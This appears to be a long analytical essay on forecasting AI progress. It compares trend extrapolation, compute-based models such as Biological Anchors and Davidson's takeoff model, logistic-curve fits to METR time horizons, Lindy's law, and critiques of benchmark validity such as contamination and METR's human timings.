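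Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives society many chances to shape the results. They call this thesis "almost tautological", and someone who expects deployment to take two years could agree with it. To argue that deployment will take decades, they need the history of earlier technologies, all of which were tools that people had to reorganise their work around. That history is good evidence if AI remains such a tool, but much weaker evidence if AI can do the reorganising. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* similarly objects to the name, arguing that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades.

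Other parts of the view could be proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They nevertheless claim in the guide that their framework would still hold even if AI achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was more guarded. He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as his example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

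Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about diffusion, even if correct, covers only effects that depend on diffusion. They acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. The capability of the best available model matters almost at once for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they base their optimism about these risks on a separate argument that society can strengthen its defences. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but not of these risks.

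## The case for forecasting from the causes of progress

A trend line does not show why AI has improved or how long the cause will last. Some forecasters therefore estimate what the improvement depends on and how quickly developers are getting more of it. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that neither AI's present abilities nor their rate of change is a good guide beyond a few years. He accepts that trends work well for tasks AI can already do passably, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks it cannot do yet, which have no trend to extend. He would estimate the difficulty of those tasks from the resources of the human brain, the available training data and how hard it is to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

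Erdil gives several examples of forecasters who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could only do what a programmer could spell out in rules, which machine learning soon disproved. Later in the decade, when the best systems classified and predicted, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

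Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu assumed that 20% of tasks are exposed to language models and that 23% of those are worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, and estimated that it would add only 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a slightly better chatbot, but not for systems that learn to do the other 95% of tasks.

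Most of these examples are evidence against forecasting from the present state of the technology, not against fitted trends. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record too. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used an estimate of that power and the falling price of chips to predict human-level AI in 2029, which we can't check yet. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used much the same reasoning to predict it for about 2010.

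### Estimating difficulty from the human brain

We know from the brain that certain resources are enough for human intelligence, so Erdil asks which of them developers already have. He measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so reaching that age takes about 10^24 FLOP. Developers can match that speed and that total, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil calculates from the limits of thermodynamics that this took far less than 10^45 FLOP.

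Erdil estimates that AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total. Nobody knows how much more they need to find an equally good algorithm, so he assigns the same chance of success to every factor of ten up to 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will have covered three of the fifteen remaining factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this in case his model is wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. Since the equal chances are based on ignorance rather than evidence, the result is mainly an argument against putting the probability near zero.

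Erdil also predicted which tasks AI would automate first. Evolution has refined perception and movement for far longer than scientific reasoning, so the brain is probably much less efficient at science and easier for AI to surpass in that area. This idea, known as Moravec's paradox, led Erdil to disagree with a 2023 study that treated a job's need for scientific skills as a sign that it would resist automation by language models.

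So far, 2026 mostly supports his ranking. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks, and language models have settled old conjectures, while physical work is still one of AI's weak areas. But this was not hard to predict in March 2025, when models were already improving quickly at mathematics. "Science" was also too broad a category. METR's researchers found no useful designs among the tests that models wrote for them, so research judgement has lagged behind mathematics. Erdil's third factor, how hard it is to get feedback, explains this better than evolution does, because a proof is much easier to check than a research plan.

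### The inputs and how fast they grow

Models of the causes of AI progress usually track effective compute, the physical computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If methods become three times as efficient, the same chips can train a model that would previously have needed three times as many. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and its *Data Insights*. It also includes rates for money and hardware that *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) took from earlier Epoch work.

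| Input | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the leading language models | 5× since 2020 | 90% interval of 4× to 6× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× since 2024 | Faster in 2023 |
| Spending on training | about 2.5× | Depends on investors |
| Computation per dollar of hardware | 1.35× to 1.6× | Depends on the years compared |
| Efficiency of training methods | about 3× | Possibly 10× or more |

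The trends in the first two rows cannot both continue for long. If training runs grow five times a year and chip sales only 2.5 times, each year's largest runs need twice the previous year's share of new chips, or must last longer. Crox expected energy to become a serious obstacle at about 10^29 FLOP per training run, and data and chip production at about 10^30. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

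The efficiency of training methods is the hardest input to measure. Researchers have to infer it from how much computation models of different ages needed to reach the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves every eight months, so efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Another study found about threefold growth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold. However, Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists tenfold or more as possible.

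*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 per year. For each level of capability, the essay takes the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them and fits a line through them. This measures how fast the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, which helps the leader much less. In the discussion of the essay, one reader thought the estimate too high but agreed that a factor of three per year was too low for catching up. A forecast of the best future models needs the rate at the frontier, which is probably lower.

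### Biological Anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is the 2020 report *Biological Anchors* by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. According to *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, her median was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

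Cotra first estimated how much computation such a model would need. She took several quantities from biology as "anchors", from the computation in one human lifetime to that of all animals over the course of evolution, and gave each a weight. She then projected how fast developers' effective compute would grow. For a single anchor and a constant growth rate, the calculation is:

years needed = log(required compute ÷ available compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

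GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI takes 10^35 FLOP, training compute must grow by a factor of 10^12. If it triples every year, that will take 12 ÷ log₁₀(3), or about 25 years. If it grows tenfold every year, it will take 12 years.

| Gap | 3× a year | 5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 21 years | 14 years | 10 years |
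| 12 orders of magnitude | 25 years | 17 years | 12 years |
| 14 orders of magnitude | 29 years | 20 years | 14 years |

If Cotra's requirement is too high by a factor of 100, the forecast date moves by four years at the slow growth rate and two at the fast one. The growth rate affects the date much more, as it does with METR's time horizon, so even such crude anchors could be useful.

### What put the date too late

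In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined the forecast. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation, when many of her contemporaries disagreed. She also came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Yet Alexander considers her median of 2052 about twenty years too late. This is his judgement and not an observed error, since 2052 is far off and ordinary human-level AI might not meet her definition. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

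Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast training methods would become more efficient. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but Epoch later measured about 200%, a factor of 3.0 instead of 1.3. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the oldest, AlexNet, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

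Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that did not exist yet. Later research suggested the opposite adjustment. Measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

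We can estimate how many years this added to Cotra's forecast. Alexander gives Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation as a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 18 years if methods improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, 15 years at the 1.7 that Hernandez and Brown measured, and 12 years at 3.0. Cotra's adjustment and the study she relied on both made her date later, as did leaving out the growing length of training runs.

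### Davidson's model and its report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that let AI speed up its own development by automating research. He measured progress by the share of work, weighted by economic value, that AI could readily take over. On his central estimates, going from 1% to 20% requires 100 times as much effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% requires a further 10,000-fold increase. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that the second stage would take only about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The model predicted full automation around 2040.

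Crox updated the model in 2025. He replaced its growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5 times a year, with Epoch's figure of about 12 times a year. He also estimated that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's ratios to extrapolate from there. This lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
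|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| With faster growth only | late 2034 |
| With the lower requirement only | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth as training became more expensive, and settled on about 2030. In his aggressive scenario, AI could do all tasks by the end of 2026, but nothing close to that had happened by November. In his conservative scenario, it could not do so until the mid-2030s.

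The lower requirement moved the date further than the faster growth did, and it has much weaker support. Crox thought AI could plausibly automate anywhere from 1% to 10% of work in 2024, and admitted that the number was hard to ground in data. The model's forecast therefore depends heavily on a guess about AI's present level, which the model was built to avoid relying on.

### How the errors accumulate

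An error in a growth rate compounds. If methods improve by a factor of 3.0 a year and the model uses 1.3, its estimate of effective compute is too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 65 after five and about 4,300 after ten. Errors in the growth rate also compounded in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts.

Errors also build up across inputs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) compares a chain of estimates to a random walk on a logarithmic scale. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. That is tolerable, but if all five are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 32. The essay's main objection is that the argument only works if every input is roughly right. Over 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor comes from nematodes (tiny worms), and the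 essay questions whether that computation tells us anything about building an AI.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more specific criticism, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could hardly measure how much machine learning had progressed by 2020.

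Alexander answers that the odd anchors had little effect on the forecast date. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and a model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, gives nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's half defence* replies that absurd extremes are a reason to distrust the method that also produced the middle estimates. It adds that a forecast based on training computation did not anticipate that developers would improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer.

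Alexander's better defence is that Cotra set out each assumption separately, so critics could find the bad one and replace it. This is an advantage only for inputs that someone can measure. Epoch can check the growth of training runs every year, but until someone builds human-level AI, nobody can check how much computation it requires. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, kept Cotra's framework but replaced her anchors with his own estimate, and *Contra Alexander's half defence* objects that this estimate was always the hard part.

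Spending deserves the most attention of the inputs that can be checked. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared Cotra's assumptions with those of participants in a forecasting tournament and found that the doubling time of spending caused more of the difference in results than any other input it compared.

A causal model can estimate how much a change in one input would delay progress, even when the amount of compute required is uncertain. Suppose effective compute has to grow a millionfold, roughly Davidson's gap between 1% and full automation. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, that takes 5.1 years. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, it would take 6.9 years.

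## Whether the growth curve will flatten, and when

People on every side of the debate accept that AI's exponential growth can't continue forever, but they disagree about when it will slow and whether the data so far show any sign of slowing. If growth stopped next year, AI systems might be limited to tasks that take a person weeks or months. Another five years of growth could raise that limit to tasks that take many years.

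### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The usual model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve or sigmoid. METR uses the same function to relate success rates to task length, but here it describes growth over time:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when y is half of K. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and y is almost exactly the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The logistic curve lies below this exponential by the fraction y/K. At 1% of its ceiling, a quantity is 1% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below.

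Suppose two AI developers both start with a time horizon of six minutes and double it at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 1,000 hours.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 h | Ceiling of 1,000 h | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 h | 0.79 h | 0.80 h | 1% |
| 5 | 3.2 h | 3.1 h | 3.2 h | 3% |
| 7 | 12.8 h | 11.3 h | 12.6 h | 10% |
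| 10 | 102 h | 51 h | 93 h | 46% |
| 12 | 410 h | 80 h | 291 h | 72% |
| 14 | 1,638 h | 94 h | 621 h | 85% |

After seven doublings, both horizons have grown more than a hundredfold but are still only 10% apart. Nobody can measure time horizons that precisely. In March 2026 METR corrected a single modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose central estimate of 12 hours is close to the values in that row, the upper end of the 95% interval is more than ten times the lower end. Noise can hide an acceleration as easily as it can create a false one. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of the previous months was real or a statistical artefact.

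Early data can show the growth rate and set a lower limit on the ceiling, but not an upper limit. If a forecaster can rule out a 10% shortfall from exponential growth, the ceiling of a logistic curve must be at least ten times the present level. This lower limit holds only if growth slows as gradually as a logistic curve does, and a trend that hits an abrupt obstacle might give no warning.

The date of the bend depends only weakly on the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 13 months.

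Whether the curve bends at all can depend on the measure. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* uses benchmark scores to question a set of charts that the management professor Ethan Mollick had presented as evidence of exponential progress. But a percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100, however capable the models become, and a quantity close to its ceiling can drive another that is still growing exponentially. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 ÷ (1 − p) steps. Raising p by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, lengthens that task from about 69 steps to about 693.

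### A forecast that growth would level off in 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that METR's data showed the growth curve had already begun to flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but put the midpoint far in the future.

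The two teams probably disagreed because they weighted errors differently. METR's method fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so a large relative error for GPT-2 amounts to seconds and barely affects the fit, while a small one for GPT-5 amounts to many minutes. The five models from 2025 therefore largely determine the shape of their curve.

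A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so we can estimate where this one levels off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR had measured horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling those horizons puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a second model that divides AI's ability into two technologies:

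h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and "base" is what the system could do without step-by-step reasoning. "Reasoning" is the contribution of training the system to reason before it answers, and is zero for systems without such training. Both change with the release date, while γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The formula multiplies the effects of base and reasoning because reasoning adds much more to a strong model than to a weak one. On this account, base ability grew exponentially until making models larger became too expensive. Reasoning then drove growth from late 2024, and the combined growth looked like a single exponential.

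To fit this model, Ge and colleagues had to choose a function for how each component changes over time, which they call the link function. They tried a logistic curve, an exponential and a B-spline (a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces), and compared the results with those of the two simpler curves. A lower error means a closer fit to METR's horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
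| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two components, logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two components, B-spline | 512 |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 |

In the logistic version, base ability passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

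The table is weak evidence for a plateau. The two-component exponential can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the reasoning term shrinks to zero, so its best fit should be at least as good. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to success and failure on individual tasks, not to the horizons used to calculate the errors in the table. They say the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also point out that their models have more parameters than METR's line, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply.

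They therefore conclude only that a plateau should be taken as seriously as continued exponential growth, which they consider plausible. They also accept that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going, and that no one can tell from METR's data whether to expect one. They later gave the paper a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and added a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

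### What later models scored

The single logistic curve, which implied a ceiling of three to four hours, failed almost at once. GPT-5.2, which was already out but not in the data, had a horizon of 5.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16.

METR measured these models on its newer, larger task suite, and its tracker lists old-suite scores only for models up to November 2025, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the change of suite can explain only a small part of the gap. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite and about three hours on the new one. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives between four and five hours, which is still below the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6.

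The results for 80% success, where the suite still had plenty of hard tasks, show no levelling off either. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the old suite. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on the new suite.

METR's original exponential was also too low, though by less, because the trend had become steeper by the spring of 2026. Doubling every seven months from two hours in mid-2025 gives about five hours by that spring, a third of what Mythos Preview achieved.

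The two-component model has to be tested on later data, because its forecast only separated from METR's in July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's November update put Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but it is second-hand, comes from yet another version of the suite, and covers only the first few months after the forecasts separated. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in the update's title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

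More data may not settle whether growth will flatten, because the model allows for new breakthroughs. If growth continues through 2027, the model's defenders can say that a breakthrough occurred. The model would be testable only if someone specified in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

A fairer way to choose between curves is to fit them to part of the data and see how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also credit reasoning with the recent growth. Neither study's curves can show how much more growth reasoning will provide.

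### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

In May, Scott Alexander replied to the February paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He observes that the end of an exponential "doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He ranks the paper first among mistaken forecasts of flattening, ahead of two series of official forecasts.

The solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency, rank second. According to Astral Codex Ten, each edition predicted that the boom in new solar power would level off, but it continued at the same rate each year. The United Nations ranks third for its projections of birth rates in countries where they were falling. It repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but the decline continued. Alexander thinks it may finally have stopped in South Korea last year, while it has not in Colombia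 or Chile.

Solar forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Official forecasts were too low because they expected growth to flatten too soon. Farmer and Lafond's trend projection for solar power in 2027 left out any flattening and was far too high, so growth must have slowed from the rate they fitted.

Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did stop. He describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better engine replaced it. The last generation, which he identifies as ramjets, reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor, and the record has stood since.

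We cannot estimate from these cases how often forecasts of flattening fail, because Alexander picked the first three for having failed. They are more useful as examples of what ends a trend. Airspeed stopped rising when the next improvement cost more than anyone wanted to pay. A forecaster who knew what engineers could build and what governments would fund had a chance of predicting that, but the curve of past records did not contain that information. AI developers also depend on investors being willing to pay for ever larger training runs.

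### A trend lasts about as long again

Alexander agrees that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives the trend, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak. For trends that nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which holds that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, you wouldn't expect a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt within the hour, but you probably would if it last erupted ten minutes ago.

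The rule can be derived from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is a years old ends within another s years only if that fraction is greater than a ÷ (a + s). The probability is:

P(ends within s years) = 1 − a ÷ (a + s)

Alexander counts AI's rapid growth from 2019, so its age, a, is 7 years. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

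| Years from now | Chance that a seven-year trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 67% |
| 63 | 90% |

The median is therefore seven more years. The mean is infinite, because the chance that the trend survives another s years, 7 ÷ (7 + s), shrinks so slowly that its sum over all future years has no limit. Alexander writes that we might expect the trend to last "on average" another seven years, which is true of the median but not the mean.

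The distinction affects Alexander's 22%. His formula is a Pareto distribution, and another distribution in that family does have a mean of seven more years. That one squares the survival probability, which raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and lowers the median to 2.9 more years. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

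Even if we accept the first version, its estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range for the time remaining of nine weeks to 273 years. The estimate also depends on when we say the trend began. If we count from 2010, when modern deep learning began, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 11%. The chance rises to 55% if we count from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, because the trend was then 20 months old at the time of Alexander's essay.

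Alexander's wording supports the late date, because he defines the rule by the time since the trend last changed shape, and AI's growth became steeper when reasoning models arrived. Counted from then, the rule gives an even chance of another change within about 20 months. That figure includes the chance of a further acceleration as well as the chance of a plateau.

### When we know too much to use the rule

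The rule is meant for cases where the forecaster knows nothing else, and any other knowledge should replace it. Someone who applied it to an 80-year-old would predict another 80 years of life. A forecaster who applied it to airspeed records just before they stopped rising would have expected decades of further gains.

The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People notice a trend once it is striking, and forecasters did not write about AI's time horizon during most of the years the chart covers. If attention peaks late in a trend's life, the trend has less time left than the rule implies.

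Knowing about AI's inputs also changes when we should expect the trend to end. Under the rule, the chance that it ends in the coming year is one in eight now, and would fall to one in fifteen if the trend survived another seven years. But the risk is probably low at first and higher later, because companies are already building the data centres for the next few years, while the limits on chips, power, data and money come closer as training runs grow. Alexander himself reports that the forecasters who study these inputs expect the current pace to be sustainable for a few more years.

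He uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof, and it works well for that. Someone who is sure that AI's growth will stop this year needs a reason, such as a specific shortage. Saying that "all exponentials become sigmoids" isn't enough, because that is equally true in every year of the trend. Someone who is sure that growth will last another decade also needs a reason.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

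Airspeed rose for so long because new engines replaced old ones. A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential if each new technology multiplies what came before. If every technology eventually multiplies the level by M, and a new one arrives every T months, the average doubling time is:

doubling time = T ÷ log₂(M)

If a new technology arrives every 12 months and each one raises the level eightfold, the level doubles every four months. If the next technology takes 24 months to arrive, the doubling time over that period is eight months, and if none arrives, the level stops rising.

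A steady supply of good ideas isn't enough to sustain exponential growth, because each new technology has to multiply the time horizon. If three successive technologies each multiply it by eight, a one-hour horizon grows to 8 hours, then 64, then 512. The first technology adds 7 hours and the third adds 448. A technology that adds a fixed number of hours contributes proportionally less as the horizon grows.

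For the trend to continue, new technologies also have to keep joining the series. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. With four curves, the product initially grows four times as fast as a single curve. It slows to about three times as fast after the first curve passes its midpoint, then to twice as fast and then to the same rate as the next two pass theirs, and finally it levels off. On a logarithmic chart, the line gets less steep long before it plateaus. METR's line has become steeper instead, so AI progress does not seem to depend on a fixed set of technologies that were all under way from the start, though new ones could still stop arriving.

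Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The last three gaps are seven, five and two years, an average of 4.7. If breakthroughs arrive at random, 4.7 years apart on average, the chance of going three years without one is 53%. This estimate is rough because the list has a 43-year gap before 2010, its entries differ greatly in importance, and people who compile such a list by looking back from today's systems tend to remember recent steps best.

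How much a gap would matter depends on how soon the current wave runs out. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts this from what is causing the wave. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. While this used a small part of their computing budget, they could increase it much faster than the budget. If it starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the budget grows fivefold, its share doubles every year and would reach 100% in less than seven years. If it starts at 10%, that would take just over three years. After that it can grow no faster than the budget.

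The essay estimates that METR's time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives for METR's November update. If that figure is right, the predicted slowdown had not begun by late 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigators at Anthropic also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks. If growth slows to threefold a year in 2027, the horizon would still double about every seven and a half months.

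## Whether gains on tests carry over to real work

Even if METR's time horizon keeps doubling, AI may not be improving as quickly at real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's chart, notes that the models of the time could not reliably do even low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. Their capabilities were clearly rising very fast in some sense, but METR thought it was unclear how this related to real-world effects.

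If AI is worse at real work than at tests but improves at the same rate, a forecast based on tests gets the rate of progress right but predicts each level of ability too early. If AI also improves more slowly at real work, the forecast's error grows with every year it covers.

### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

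| Feature | METR's tasks | Much real work |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program scores the result | People judge the result and may disagree |
| Other agents | None | Colleagues, customers and rivals act too |
| Resources | Limits rarely matter | Money or computing time can run out |
| Mistakes | One mistake rarely ruins the attempt | One mistake can lose data or a customer |
| Environment | Changes only when the AI acts | Changes while the AI is working |

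Automatic scoring probably restricts the choice of test tasks more than anything else. It requires answers in a fixed format and a definition of success that a program can apply, which excludes most work that depends on judgement. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and that their goals change along the way. He expects such complications to matter more as AI takes on tasks that last weeks or months. Tests of that length are also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

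Kwa and colleagues turned the differences between test tasks and real work into 16 "messiness factors" and used them to score every task that takes a person a minute or longer. In early 2025, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, though part of the shortfall may be due to length, since messy tasks are often long. Success rates had been rising at a similar pace on both halves, so messiness seemed to lower them without slowing their rise.

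In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because they perceived images poorly.

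These comparisons all use tests with definite answers, so they are weak evidence about judgement. In METR's November update, models designed evaluations, which people then rated, and also scored philosophical arguments. The models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments, Newsroom America reports. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. AI's judgement could therefore fall further behind its coding and mathematics as developers spend more on this kind of training. The ratings of the evaluation designs have improved, which is some evidence that judgement is improving too, but nobody can convert those ratings into a doubling time.

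### Witkin's objections and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He thinks METR should have made its headline the result for the messier tasks, which METR itself says are closer to real work. He also argues that the rest of the data is unreliable.

One problem is contamination, which means that a model has seen a test or its solution during training. A model that has memorised an answer can pass without being able to do similar work. Most tasks in the original study that take people between a minute and five hours came from HCAST, a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

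His other reason is how METR collected the human timings. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and used about three successful timings per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more. Bonuses partly offset this. Anyone who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. On a four-hour task at $75 an hour, taking an extra hour earned $75 but risked losing a $300 bonus. People with no hope of being fastest still had a reason to go slowly, so the timings may be somewhat too long.

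Timings that are uniformly too long don't change the slope. Contamination is more serious for a trend forecast, because later models have had more opportunity to see the tasks. Developers can also deliberately train for the tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, the pseudonymous shash42 points out that only 14 tasks cover an important part of the range, and that HCAST's published descriptions show what tasks of that length involve. Many are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could commission similar ones for training. Progress on those tasks would then be faster than progress elsewhere, which would make the measured slope too steep even if no one cheated.

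METR concedes some of the points about level. It warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do all intellectual work that takes people two hours, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

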